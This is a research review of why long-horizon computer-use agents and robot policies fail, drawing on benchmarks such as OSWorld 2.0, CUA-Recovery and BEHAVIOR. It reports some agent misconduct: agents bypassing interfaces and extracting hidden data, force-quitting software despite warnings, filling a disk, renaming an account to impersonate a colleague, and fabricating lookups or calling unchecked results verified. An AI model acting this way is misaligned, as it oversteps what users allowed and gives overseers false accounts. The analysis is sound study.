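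Allowing agents more steps raised their partial scores more than their completion rates. On the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, increasing the limit from 300 to 500 steps raised Claude Opus 4.7's partial score from 39.8% to 49.1%, but its completion rate only from 13.0% to 13.9%. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps, so a lack of steps does not explain its failures.

### How the runs fail

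*OSWorld 2.0* sorts the observed failures into five kinds. One is missing domain knowledge, as when an agent builds a plausible-looking bracket in the design program FreeCAD but gets the geometry wrong. Such a gap in knowledge would spoil a short task as easily as a long one. The other four kinds depend more on what happens during a run.

Stale information caused failures in a purchase-order task. While the agent is reading one request, a chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and vendor constraints again. Agents tended to keep acting on their first understanding. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook in good order but missed a colleague's approval of one purchase. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying code directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it.

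Screens can also change between observation and action. On a hotel booking page, a promotional pop-up keeps moving while the agent decides what to do. The agent correctly identifies the close button in the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the click arrives. Better reasoning would not help, and longer reasoning would probably make the problem worse by giving the button more time to move. The test harness alone adds a three-second wait after every action.

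The benchmark includes an expense claim task, similar to the invented example used so far, in which the agent skips verification. The agent reads the rules on account codes, compares the receipts with bank charges and submits the claim. The claim can still contain wrong fields or lack supporting documents, because the agent treated submitting it as proof that it was right.

The same task illustrates lost task state. Claude Opus 4.7 carried much of the evidence through a long series of screens, but the exact daily allowances and the attachment details had changed by the time it submitted. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes such losses to agents that keep task state only in their compressed reasoning. This failure is drift in the record, but it could also be classed as skipped verification, because a final comparison with the receipts would have caught it. The types are useful descriptions, but they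 overlap too much to serve as separate causes.

The developers tagged each task with the difficulties it was meant to pose, such as conflicting sources or a changing environment. Results are often wrongly attributed to such difficulties when the agent failed before reaching them or found a way around them. To avoid this error, the developers labelled each run for three models by whether the agent handled the difficulty, was blocked by it or never met it. Across models, scores were lowest on tasks that require the agent to infer something unstated, track many items, reconcile conflicting sources or keep up with changes.

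Some agents made progress in ways a user would not want. In 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. One agent repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about document recovery. Another had 398 MB of disk space left and downloaded 372 MB of audio for a mixing task, after which the disk filled up. It is debatable whether this is goal drift, since the agents were still working on their assigned tasks but ignored limits that a careful person would respect without being told.

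### Effort spent on repair

*OSWorld 2.0* also divides runs into five-step windows and classifies the activity in each. Recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of each examined model's effort. For Claude Opus 4.7, recovery made up under 2% and repair about 3%. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that agents put almost no effort into fixing their mistakes and that more self-repair should bring large gains.

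The small share of steps spent on recovery is weaker evidence that agents repair errors poorly than it seems, because a system that recovers well could have a similar share. In the earlier recovery example, a system that repaired 80% of its errors spent only 12 of 312 steps doing so, or under 4%. Runs in which an agent notices a problem and submits anyway are better evidence of poor repair.

### Several actions per step

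Two of the models ran both with one action per step and with batching, where the model issues several actions at once and the harness carries them out before the model decides what to do next.

| Model and setting | Tasks completed | Partial score | Steps per task | Actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, single actions | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | 191 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | 482 |
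| Claude Opus 4.7, single actions | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | 318 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | 597 |

Batching roughly halved the number of steps, while the number of actions rose steeply and the cost per task fell by only about 5%. With batching, Opus 4.8 completed about two more of the 108 tasks and Opus 4.7 about five more, so chance could account for much of the gain. It is safer to conclude that these agents did no worse overall when they looked at the screen half as often.

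Most software stays the same until someone acts on it, which is probably why an agent loses little by filling in five fields without checking the screen after each one. Batching actions this way also leaves more room under the 500-step limit and probably slows the growth of the context. Like the action chunks of robot policies, a batch can go wrong if something moves after the last observation. In the booking task, any later click in a batch would rely on an even older screenshot, although the overall scores don't show how batching affected such tasks.

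The comparison also shows that "accuracy per step" means little on its own. Under the p^n model, a 13.9% completion rate over 318 steps implies an accuracy of 99.4% per step, and 18.2% over 161 steps implies 98.9%, so Opus 4.7's calculated accuracy was lower when it completed more tasks.

### Newer scores

Scores have risen a good deal since June. *CUA-RECOVERY* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, where the best result in September 2026 was 44.3% full completion and a 77.7% partial score. That entry, Claude Opus 5 with batching and maximum reasoning, was still at the top on 23 November. By the same calculation as before, it earned about 60% of the available credit on the tasks it did not finish, up from 43% for Opus 4.8.

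The size of the improvement is uncertain. The leaderboard lists another result for Claude Opus 5 at the same settings, 31.4% and 68.3%, without explaining the difference. Steel, a benchmark-tracking website, identifies the lower scores as a run by Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's partners. It also warns that the June and August releases of the benchmark differ in tasks and grading. According to Steel, Anthropic's own figures for its newer Claude Fable 5.1, 41.7% and 77.9%, come from modified tasks and grading, so they can't show how large the improvement is. GPT-6.2 Astra, which launched on 17 November according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), is not on the leaderboard.

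The failure analysis covers no model newer than Claude Opus 4.8, and the mix of failures may differ in later models. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), a newer study, complicates the claim in *OSWorld 2.0* that basic control of the interface is no longer the problem. It breaks more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, each dependent on earlier ones, to find where runs fail. The failures of the models tested still included misplaced clicks and actions irrelevant to the current subgoal. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

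### Lengthening tasks on purpose

The long tasks in OSWorld 2.0 differ from its short ones in content as well as length. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents HORIZON, a benchmark that tries to vary only length. It measures a task's length by the smallest number of useful actions needed to complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight such actions, so the task's length is eight even if an agent tries the same failing button 50 times.

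The benchmark lengthens tasks in two ways. Depth extension adds required steps, such as one or two permission checks in an operating-system task or two or three filters in a database query. Breadth extension combines independent tasks into one, so the agent must also switch between them and check that one has not disturbed another. For example, a robot that has stacked cubes might have to confirm that they are still in place before it lines up a sphere.

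Wang, Bai and colleagues collected more than 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 variants and Claude models in four domains: the web, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They sorted the failures into seven categories:

- Environment: a shell command fails for lack of permission, and the agent continues as if it had worked.
- Instruction: a robot told to put a block in the "mismatching" bowl puts it in the matching one.
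- False assumption: an agent assumes that every database table has a column for the creation date.
- Planning: an agent deletes a backup before it has finished transferring the data.
- History error accumulation: earlier mistakes compound in later steps.
- Memory limitation: the agent's memory or context fails to preserve what the task needs.
- Catastrophic forgetting: the agent loses a constraint it received earlier.

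As tasks got longer, planning and memory problems came to account for most failures. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that there is no single task length at which agents break down, and the length varied greatly between domains. Simulated robots could handle a single movement reliably but fail completely on a sequence of three, whereas web agents could remain robust at similar step counts.

They attribute the decline partly to small error rates that multiply over dependent steps. This cannot explain the robots' decline. A robot that succeeds at 95% of single movements should complete three in a row 86% of the time, and its success rate on each movement would have to be under about 46% to bring that below 10%. Something about the sequence must make the movements harder, such as objects left in awkward positions or a plan in the wrong order.

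Differences in the preferred way to lengthen tasks also weaken the comparison between domains. Depth extension suits operating systems and databases, and breadth extension suits the web and robots. Joining independent tasks lowers the success rate even if length does no harm, so only a combined rate below the product of the separate rates would suggest that length itself does harm.

A language model assigned the failure categories. On a test set of 40 trajectories, its agreement with human labels had a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human annotators agreed with each other less, with a kappa of 0.61, so the categories leave room for judgement. For example, Wang, Bai and colleagues also use the mismatching bowl to illustrate a false assumption, reasoning that the robot assumed the usual matching task. The movements are identical in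 both examples, so choosing between the two categories requires a guess about the model's reasoning.

### Where errors enter a failed run

Labels of this kind describe a failure but not where it began. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues tried to trace each failure to the earliest fault that contributed to it.

In one recorded run, an agent at a simulated software company has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code is located. The agent is logged into the company chat as an administrator, and instead of looking Alex up, it renames its own account "Alex Turner". It then sends the question to a different colleague and spends the remaining 81 turns reporting that it is waiting for a reply. Only two of the run's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, so counting steps would not show what went wrong.

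The main study covers 95 other failed runs. Of these, 29 are by Magentic-One, in which one agent directs others that browse the web, read files and write code. Another 59 are by CaptainAgent, in which a manager agent assembles a team of role-playing experts, and seven come from a mix of systems. Nearly all the tasks involve answering questions or programming, and in 92 of the 95 runs no action affected a shared or outside system. The study therefore contains almost no evidence about irreversible changes made through an interface.

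In the Magentic-One and CaptainAgent runs, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. The failure became visible a median of 5.5 steps later, though the longest delay was 126 steps. Hu and colleagues found a longer median delay, 17 steps, in agents that operate desktop software. Of the original faults, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as a lookup the agent never performed.

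In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those 68 runs, no agent acted on the evidence. Most often, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence but did not change what it was doing. For example, one agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

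A problem was flagged in 29 runs, and an agent responded in 34, for example by retrying or replanning. None of these responses fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same loop returned in another form. Wang, Wen and colleagues judge that restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough for it to recover in 35 runs. In 56 others, the restored agent would have repeated the fault because it was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule.

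Claude did all the annotation, with a separate instance reading each trajectory and filling in 38 fields. No human annotated the same runs for comparison. The sample covers fewer than half of the prepared trajectories, and the researchers took them in batches rather than at random, although the run lengths match those of the full collection.

Every step the annotator cited had to correspond to a line in the trajectory, and a program checked the format of the records. For 88 runs, the researchers could also compare the step the annotator marked as the origin with the step people had earlier marked as decisive. The two were within one step of each other in 52 runs, including 40 exact matches. The annotator's step was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. Some difference is expected because a wrong belief can enter the plan several steps before an agent acts on it.

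A text search through 58 Magentic-One runs showed that the model provider's content filter had stopped the directing agent in 26 of them. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed another agent, usually the web-browsing agent, in 21 of the 25. These runs may well contain early mistakes, but they would probably have failed even without them.

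### From records to causes

All three studies rely on a person or model to infer a cause from a trajectory. The 95-run study is also limited because it includes only failed runs. Agents that noticed contrary evidence and fully corrected their mistakes were more likely to succeed, and successful runs were excluded. This makes it unsurprising that none of the recorded responses removed the error. The 88% figure has the same bias. Estimating how often agents ignore evidence in general would require applying the same protocol to successful runs.

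Fatal errors can tend to come early in failed runs even if agents are no more error-prone at the start than later. Suppose that every step carries the same risk of a fatal error and 10% of runs succeed. After a fraction u of the run, the share of runs without a fatal error is 0.1^u. Half of the failed runs, or 45% of all runs, have had their fatal error when 0.1^u = 0.55, which gives u = 0.26. The median fatal error therefore comes about a quarter of the way through. With a success rate of 2.5%, it comes at u = 0.18, which matches the figure in the study.

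In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept the wrong information after the fault and used it again. Only 34 runs had a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure. This looks more like one or two consequential errors that persist than many small ones that add up. The purchase-order runs in OSWorld 2.0 fit this pattern, since an early decision became part of the plan and later messages did not change it. However, the protocol favours this interpretation because it requires one primary fault per run, and the gradual loss of detail in the expense claim fits it poorly.

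On balance, the recorded runs suggest that tasks fail from a few decisive errors more than from a gradual build-up of small ones. They are much weaker evidence that one error makes new ones more likely, since an agent can ruin a task by reusing a single wrong figure without making new errors any more often. Both can happen in the same run, and a reader of the trajectory often cannot tell whether an earlier mistake caused a later one or the later one would have happened anyway.

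Rerunning the task from a saved state, as in the experiments on agents' histories, would be a stronger test. Researchers could correct only the suspected fault, continue the run several times, and compare the results with uncorrected runs from the same point. The uncorrected runs are needed because an agent that makes a mistake once may avoid it on the next attempt. If the corrected runs succeeded much more often, the fault would have been decisive. Wang, Wen and colleagues did not rerun any agents, so their estimates of which measures would have prevented each failure are judgements based on a written record.

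## What recorded runs of robots show

Robot simulators can restore a scene from the middle of a task, so researchers can start a policy there from a clean state and compare the result with runs in which the policy reached that point by its own actions. This is close to the rerun test that the studies of interface agents lack. Most of the evidence comes from simulation, with far fewer trials on real arms.

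### How researchers score long manipulation

In CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, a robot receives instructions for a chain of up to five tasks, and its score is the number it completes before the first failure. *HELM* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 3.02 for OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model. If every task had the same independent success probability p, the average would be p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵, which equals 3.02 when p is about 84%. But the average would be the same if about 60% of the chains succeeded completely and the rest failed at the first task. Testing whether the tasks are independent requires each task's success rate from a clean start as well as its rate within a chain.

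Tests of robots on household tasks usually give partial credit. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly competition, a simulated two-armed robot on a wheeled base does chores such as cooking hot dogs. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the "Q-score" for each run as the fraction of goal conditions that hold. This resembles the partial score in OSWorld 2.0. It can be harsh because a nearly met condition, such as a camera almost attached to its tripod, earns nothing.

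For real robots that work for hours, a common measure is how often a person has to step in. If a robot needs two interventions an hour, at a constant rate, it has an 82% chance of getting through a six-minute task without one. The count also depends on the supervisor, because a cautious one steps in more often with the same robot.

### Skills alone and in sequence

In *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared robot skills run individually and in sequence in the BEHAVIOR simulator. They trained versions of the vision-language-action model π0.5 on separate skills, such as moving to an object, picking it up or opening a door. In one test, each skill started from a state saved from a human demonstration. In the other, an agent called the same skills one after another, checked the camera images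 every 200 simulator steps, and could retry or replan.

The skills succeeded in 90 of 104 attempts (87%) from clean states. If the skills in a chain succeed independently at this rate p and the first failure ends the run, the average share of an n-skill task completed is (p + p² + … + pⁿ) / n.

| Task | Skills in sequence | Share completed if independent | Share actually completed |
|---|---|---|---|
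| Turn on radio | 4 | 71% | 50% |
| Make microwave popcorn | 8 | 55% | 46% |
| Move boxes to storage | 10 | 49% | 30% |
| Pick up trash | 12 | 44% | 22% |
| Put shoes on rack | 14 | 40% | 12% |
| Freeze pies | 26 | 24% | 6% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 12.4 | 45% | 20% |

The robot did worse than the formula predicted on all ten tasks, even though the agent could retry, which the formula does not account for. Skills therefore seem to fail more often in a chain than they would if their failures were independent. Zeng and colleagues report a similar shortfall. OpenVLA succeeded on 91.2% of tasks averaging 2.3 subgoals, which would imply about 79% at 5.8 subgoals if failures were independent, but it achieved only 58.4%. This comparison is weaker because the longer tasks also differ in content.

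The size of the gap depends heavily on how one judges a skill. A vision-language model with human review judged the isolated skills, while one person scored the chains from video and gave no credit for valid alternative plans. The gap would disappear if a stricter judge had put the isolated rate at 68%. A rate that low is plausible, because in *Behavior-Skill* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a differently trained π0.5 completed only 48.4% of isolated skills from 50 BEHAVIOR tasks when the simulator checked for success.

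Ma and colleagues also report a case where independent skill failures are enough to explain the result. On the popcorn task, π0.5 completed 75% of the skills from clean states but scored 10% on the whole task. The task has eight skills, and 0.75⁸ is about 10%. In the same simulator, the success rate for opening a door ranged from 9% in the popcorn task to 78% when cooking hot dogs. An average across skills hides such differences, and a task that includes a skill with a 9% success rate will usually fail at that skill, however well the others work.

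Changing only the starting state removes most of these doubts. In *ManiUnit*, Wei, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 420 moments at which a skill begins in a demonstration and restored each in three versions: as recorded, with the robot's base moved, and with some arm or torso joints moved. They kept the instruction and success condition the same and rejected versions that broke a precondition, such as holding the right object. One VLA's success rate was 60% from the recorded state, 51% with the base moved and 27% with the joints moved. On a smaller set, π0.5's rates were 80%, 66% and 53%.

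The policy therefore depends on starting a skill in roughly the same posture as the demonstrators did. The previous skill can succeed and still leave the robot in a different posture, which causes a distribution shift between the two skills. The numbers don't measure how often this happens in ordinary runs, because Wei and colleagues chose how far to move the joints.

### Household tasks in simulation

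The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge has 100 tasks, which took human demonstrators just under six minutes each on average. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists the official results on private test scenes.

| Entry | Tasks | Time limit | Q-score | Runs fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 50 | 2 × human time | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| 2026 winner | 100 | 1.5 × human time | 0.683 | 48.2% |
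| 2026 second place | 100 | 1.5 × human time | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 2026 sixth place | 100 | 1.5 × human time | 0.484 | 28.9% |

Full completion nearly quadrupled in a year despite the tighter time limit, although half the tasks are new. *Openpi Comet* (2025), which describes the 2025 runner-up, counts only 22 of the 50 tasks as completed. The 2026 winner earned about 39% of the available credit in the runs it did not complete, slightly less than the 43% that Claude Opus 4.8 earned on unfinished tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

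Results that teams measure themselves should be read with some caution. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports a Q-score of 0.641 and 45.4% full completion for its system, A²-MEAS, on the public scenes. The fourth-placed entry, which used a method of the same name, had 0.498 and 32.0% in the official private results, though the two systems may be different versions. He and colleagues had almost identical public and private scores.

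When He and colleagues also combined their best result for each scene across all their past evaluations, full completion rose from 41% to 79.5%. Choosing the best results afterward exaggerates what one system can do, and the evaluations used different settings. Still, for most of the scenes that the final version failed, at least one other version succeeded, so a lasting inability to do the tasks cannot explain all of the failures.

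Larchenko and colleagues, who won in 2025 and came ninth in 2026, examined why runs fail. They labelled the failures of both systems by hand on the same ten tasks, and split an episode between causes when it had several. The learned policy's full completion rate rose from 20% to 36%:

- Failures from doing things in the wrong order fell from 13.0 to 6.7 episodes.
- Failures in which the robot fell over dropped from 7.2 to 4.5.
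- Failures of dexterity, mostly inaccurate picking up or placing, went from 29.8 to 32.2, which is about half of the 2026 failures.

The number of dexterity failures may have stayed high because more runs now last long enough to reach the difficult handling. Larchenko and colleagues did notice better recovery from handling mistakes.

A single failed grasp still ended many episodes, as imitation-learning theory would predict given that the demonstrations contained almost no recoveries. In one run, however, the policy dropped a beetroot, picked it up and carried on. In another, it put a bin down too early and then dropped the can straight in, skipping its usual step of picking the bin up. Larchenko and colleagues think that training on 100 tasks instead of 50 gave the policy more actions to draw on.

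A robot that does steps in the wrong order can end up in a situation that no demonstration covers, such as standing in front of a closed fridge with both hands full. Unfamiliar scenes may have a similar effect. On the bacon-cooking task, the Q-score fell from 0.757 in 2025 to zero in 2026. In seven of the ten test scenes, the tray was about 41 centimetres lower than in any training demonstration. But the policy also scored zero in the other three, so the tray's height cannot fully explain the drop.

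For 14 tasks on which the policy was weak, the team let the language model GPT-6 Astra control the robot through tools that measure positions and move the gripper to a target. The language model's average Q-score was 0.639, against 0.108 for the policy. The comparison is biased towards the language model because the team chose the tasks partly by how well the model did on them, the model practised each task beforehand, and the simulation paused while it reasoned. The model had most trouble with precise or fast movements such as pouring, and it could loop when a task looked finished but wasn't.

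### A real low-cost arm

*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports 320 hardware trials on the SO-101, a cheap tabletop arm with loose joints and imprecise motors. Yu and Qiu trained three VLAs (π0.5, Wall-X and SmolVLA) and ACT, an imitation-learning model without language pretraining, on 100 demonstrations of each of four tasks, then gave each model 20 attempts at each task. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed the task without human help.

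| Model | Move a pen | Sort by colour | Pack snacks in a box | Put pen in holder | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 95% | 10% | 55% | 65% | 8 of 26 (30.8%) |
| Wall-X | 95% | 0% | 30% | 80% | 8 of 39 (20.5%) |
| ACT | 75% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 2 of 31 (6.5%) |
| SmolVLA | 70% | 5% | 10% | 45% | 1 of 31 (3.2%) |

Packing is the closest to a long task, because the robot has to repeat a pick-and-place until every snack is in the box. If the robot succeeded with each object 95% of the time and errors were independent, the success rate would fall to 55% only after about 12 objects, and to 30% after about 23. The robot probably had fewer snacks to pack than that, so either snacks are harder to grasp than pens or errors with earlier snacks make later ones harder to pack. The trials do not separate these two explanations.

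Yu and Qiu sort failures into four types:

- Unstable grasp: the gripper misses the object or loses it.
- Repetition loop: the arm repeats a movement without making progress.
- State mismatch: the policy continues as if an earlier step had worked, for example by carrying an object that it failed to pick up.
- Imprecision: the arm does the right thing but not accurately enough, as when the pen misses the holder.

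The paper describes assigning each failed trial one main failure type, but the percentages for ACT add up to about 300%, so the labels must overlap. Unstable grasps and repetition loops each appear in more than 90% of failed trials for every model, so these labels cannot show which problem came first. State mismatch varies more between models, ranging from 98% of failed trials for ACT to 46% for π0.5.

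The recovery rates are based on very few cases. π0.5 recovered in 8 of 26 opportunities, which gives a 95% interval of about 17% to 50%. That overlaps heavily with Wall-X's interval of 11% to 36%. SmolVLA's interval is about 1% to 16%, so π0.5 probably recovers more often than SmolVLA. Six of π0.5's eight recoveries came in the packing task. In colour sorting, the four models together recovered once in 39 opportunities.

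The definition of an opportunity is also unclear. Yu and Qiu say it is any failure event, but ACT failed 53 trials and has only 31 opportunities. Someone must have judged which failures to count, and counting more of them would lower all four rates.

### Moved cameras and shifted starting positions

LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which current VLAs score above 90%. Several groups have made altered versions to test how VLAs perform when conditions differ from the training data. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies the camera, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, sensor noise and the layout of objects.

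*RoboSeed* (2026) ran one model on both versions without further training. The model succeeded in 97% of standard trials and 80% of altered ones. On the altered trials, it scored about 95% under changed lighting and 94% with new backgrounds, but 66% with a moved camera and 61% with a different starting position for the robot. Changes in geometry reduced success far more than changes in appearance, though the groups of trials also differ in difficulty.

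Two other simulated benchmarks increase the change in stages. In *LIBERO-RIG*, which alters the physical set-up, eight models averaged 93% success with no change, and 91%, 85%, 77%, 59% and 51% at five increasing levels of severity. Moving the scene camera to a new mount reduced success the most, by nearly half. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), the success rate of the VLA GR00T-N1.7 fell from 60% to 34% and then 17% as noise in the gripper's pose increased, while changes in brightness made little difference.

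All eight models in LIBERO-RIG were least robust on the suite with the longest tasks. This could happen simply because success rates multiply across subgoals. If a moved camera lowers success on each subgoal from 98% to 90%, success on a task with two subgoals falls from 96% to 81%, but success on a task with six falls from 89% to 53%.

These changes are present from the start of a run, so they are not drift. But if a policy's success rate falls by a third when someone moves the arm or camera, it will probably also fall somewhat when the policy itself has put the arm in the wrong place.

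### From an off-centre grasp to a failed run

In the earlier example of the cup and shelf, suppose the robot stops its base three centimetres from where the demonstrators usually stopped. Nothing has failed yet, but the arm now has to reach in a posture that is rare in the training data, like the shifted starting positions in Wei and colleagues' study. The gripper then closes a centimetre off centre.

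*CARE* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures failed grasps by the distance and angle between gripper and object when the gripper closes. For placements, it measures the offset from the target when the gripper opens. At these moments a continuous error becomes a discrete one. Before contact, the arm can correct a one-centimetre error by moving one centimetre. Once the fingers have closed on a cup, its weight twists it in the grip with a force that grows with the offset. Friction can resist that force only up to a limit, so a slightly larger offset can make the cup turn or slip.

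If the cup slips out, it may lie on its side behind the gripper, giving the wrist camera a view that does not appear in the demonstrations. In LIBERO-Plus, models misjudged the target's position when cameras were moved, and an unfamiliar wrist view could plausibly cause the same error. The next grasp then misses too, and the arm may repeat it until time runs out. The policy may instead move on to the shelf with an empty gripper, the state mismatch that Yu and Qiu observed.

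Simulation may make the middle of this sequence look too easy. The BEHAVIOR simulator can attach an object to the gripper once it counts as grasped, and Wei et al. and Ma et al. both restore this attachment when they load a saved state. As a result, some off-centre grasps that would slip on a real arm probably hold in simulation.

### Undoing and noticing physical mistakes

An interface agent can often undo an edit with one command, but a robot that drops a cup has to find it, choose a new grasp and lift it again, and any of these steps can fail. Xiao and colleagues tested how well policies recover by starting them from failed states in simulation. π0, a predecessor of π0.5, recovered in 39% of trials after small problems such as a missed grasp or a misplaced object, but in only 16% after an object had tipped over, dropped or blocked the target. These policies had trained on corrective demonstrations,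 so policies trained without them might do worse.

A robot can also recover from some errors without undoing them. The robot that dropped the beetroot only had to reach a state from which it could finish the job, even if that differed from its state before the drop. A robot cannot reach such a state after breaking a glass or spilling milk.

Physical mistakes are often easier to notice than a mistyped figure because they show up on camera. Rui and colleagues used a vision-language model to classify whether each skill had worked from head and wrist images. Two people later checked a sample of the failures it reported, without knowing its verdicts. Of the 21 cases they could decide on, 20 were real failures. The audit does not show how many failures the model missed.

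Policies don't always use visible evidence that a step has failed. In nearly half of its failed trials on the SO-101 arm, even π0.5 carried on as if a failed step had worked. Some physical facts are also invisible. GPT-6 Astra received no contact or force readings, so it had to judge from images and finger positions whether a grasp was holding.

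## Tests of stability measures for interface agents

A developer can try to reduce drift by changing the model's training, changing the context it receives, intervening before or after each action, or running a task several times and keeping the best result. Interface agents have one advantage over robots here, because a developer can often copy, save and restore the software the agents work in.

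### Noticing and repairing inherited errors

In CUA-Recovery, a benchmark from October 2026, Hu and colleagues measure how well agents notice and repair errors that agents made themselves. Earlier data sets mostly contain bad clicks and similar slips, whose effects are visible on the next screen.

The tasks come from MyPCBench, a simulated personal computer with up to 17 applications. Hu and colleagues joined them into 477 longer workflows, in which the output of one task is an input to the next. A program computes the correct value at every stage. When an agent failed a test workflow, human annotators checked which step was the root cause. They defined this as the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which it could still have finished. Experts repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes, so each history contained a single error.

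In one run, a user asked Kimi-K3 for his usual order from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. The agent failed to open the order history at step 3 but carried on. The mistake became apparent only at step 43, when the agent reported that it had finished.

The test set has 2,250 such states from 100 workflows. In each, an agent resumes a run that it failed earlier, starting 0 to 25 steps after the root cause of the failure. It receives the recorded history with the 20 latest screenshots, gets no warning of an error, and can take up to 100 more steps. A language model then reads the agent's first three passages of reasoning and judges whether the agent has recognised a problem in the earlier work. Pass@3 is the share of states from which at least one of three runs completes the task.

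| Agent | States | Errors noticed | Pass@3 after takeover | Pass@3 from a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69 | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 18.8–44.0% | 0–7.7% | 68.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% | 66.9% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 14.3–25.8% | 0–1.2% | 9.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 14.1–26.1% | 0–0.9% | 5.1% |

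The ranges cover the six takeover depths, and the last column shows results for the original, shorter MyPCBench tasks. No agent noticed more than 44.0% of its errors at any depth, and none had a Pass@3 above 25.5%.

The errors are hard to notice because most are wrong decisions that leave the screen looking normal. Planning and perception faults, such as choosing a record from the wrong year, made up 57.3% of root causes, while execution faults made up 19.1%. The median error took 17 steps to surface. In 60% of the failures where the error surfaced, it did so only at the last step of the run.

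Noticing the error helped only a little. Averaged over the six agents, single runs passed 15.6% of the time when the agent had recognised the error and 12.2% when it hadn't. Agents often named the error but left the affected data unchanged, like the agents in failed runs that acknowledged contrary evidence and carried on.

These pass rates are hard to reconcile with the Pass@3 results. Three attempts should succeed at least as often as one, but the average of each agent's best Pass@3 score is only 10.8%. The two measures use different graders. A program checks the final state of a single run, while for Pass@3 a language model must approve every item on a list of requirements. The language model is stricter than the program in at least some cases. Hu and colleagues also describe Pass@3 in one place as success in all three runs, which would lower the scores considerably. The conclusion that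 agents rarely recover holds under either definition, but the exact ceiling of 25.5% is doubtful.

The figures for the strongest agents also rest on few cases. GPT-5.5 has 69 states across six depths, or about 12 per depth, so a single state changes its score by about 8 points. Hu and colleagues note that between depths 20 and 25, as the screenshot of the root cause leaves the context, its Pass@3 falls from 25.5% to 18.9% while awareness rises. They suggest that symptoms become easier to see as their cause becomes harder to trace. This is plausible, but the fall of 6.6 points is smaller than the change a single state would typically make. Later depths also contain different failures, those whose evidence appeared late.

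Comparisons between agents need similar caution. Kimi-K3 does well from a clean start but notices few of its own errors, and Hu and colleagues conclude that ordinary skill doesn't predict awareness of errors. But Kimi-K3 avoids the easier mistakes, so those it does make may be harder to notice than OpenCUA's.

### Training on verified repairs

Hu and colleagues also trained a model to recover from errors. They placed Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in erroneous states from the training workflows and gave it a hint that named the wrong step. If eight attempts failed, they added the conflicting evidence to the hint, and then the affected data. If the model still failed, a teacher model made one last attempt. The first continuation that a program accepted became a training example, with the hint removed. This produced 8,577 examples, averaging 60 steps each.

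A control model trained on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows.

| Training data | Errors noticed | Partial score after takeover | Pass@3 after takeover | Pass@3, MyPCBench | Pass@3, Odysseys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Repaired runs | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

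This is the most convincing result in the study because the control separates the effect of learning to repair from the effect of extra practice on long tasks. The gain on MyPCBench could partly come from familiarity, since the workflows were built from its tasks. But on Odysseys, which uses live websites outside the training environment, training on repaired runs still produced a larger gain than training on successful ones.

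Even so, the trained model completed only 1.9% of the tasks it took over, and none of those from its base model's failures at depths 20 and 25. It learned to notice errors and fix some of the damage. It did better on fresh states from Kimi-K3's failures, with a Pass@3 of 16.6% at depth 0, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3 itself.

Like DAgger, the method trains on states that the agent's mistakes create, but it replaces the expert with a program that recognises when a task is finished. Training took 18 hours on 64 graphics processors. The program is the bigger obstacle, since few real offices could supply one. Hu and colleagues could write theirs because they had built the workflows and knew every correct value.

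### Returning to an earlier state

Repair can also mean going back to the last good state and continuing from there. Bang and colleagues study this with ReTrace, a test method also dated October 2026. Because part of the state is hidden, they count a state as restored if the same later actions lead to the same outcome.

The test works as follows:

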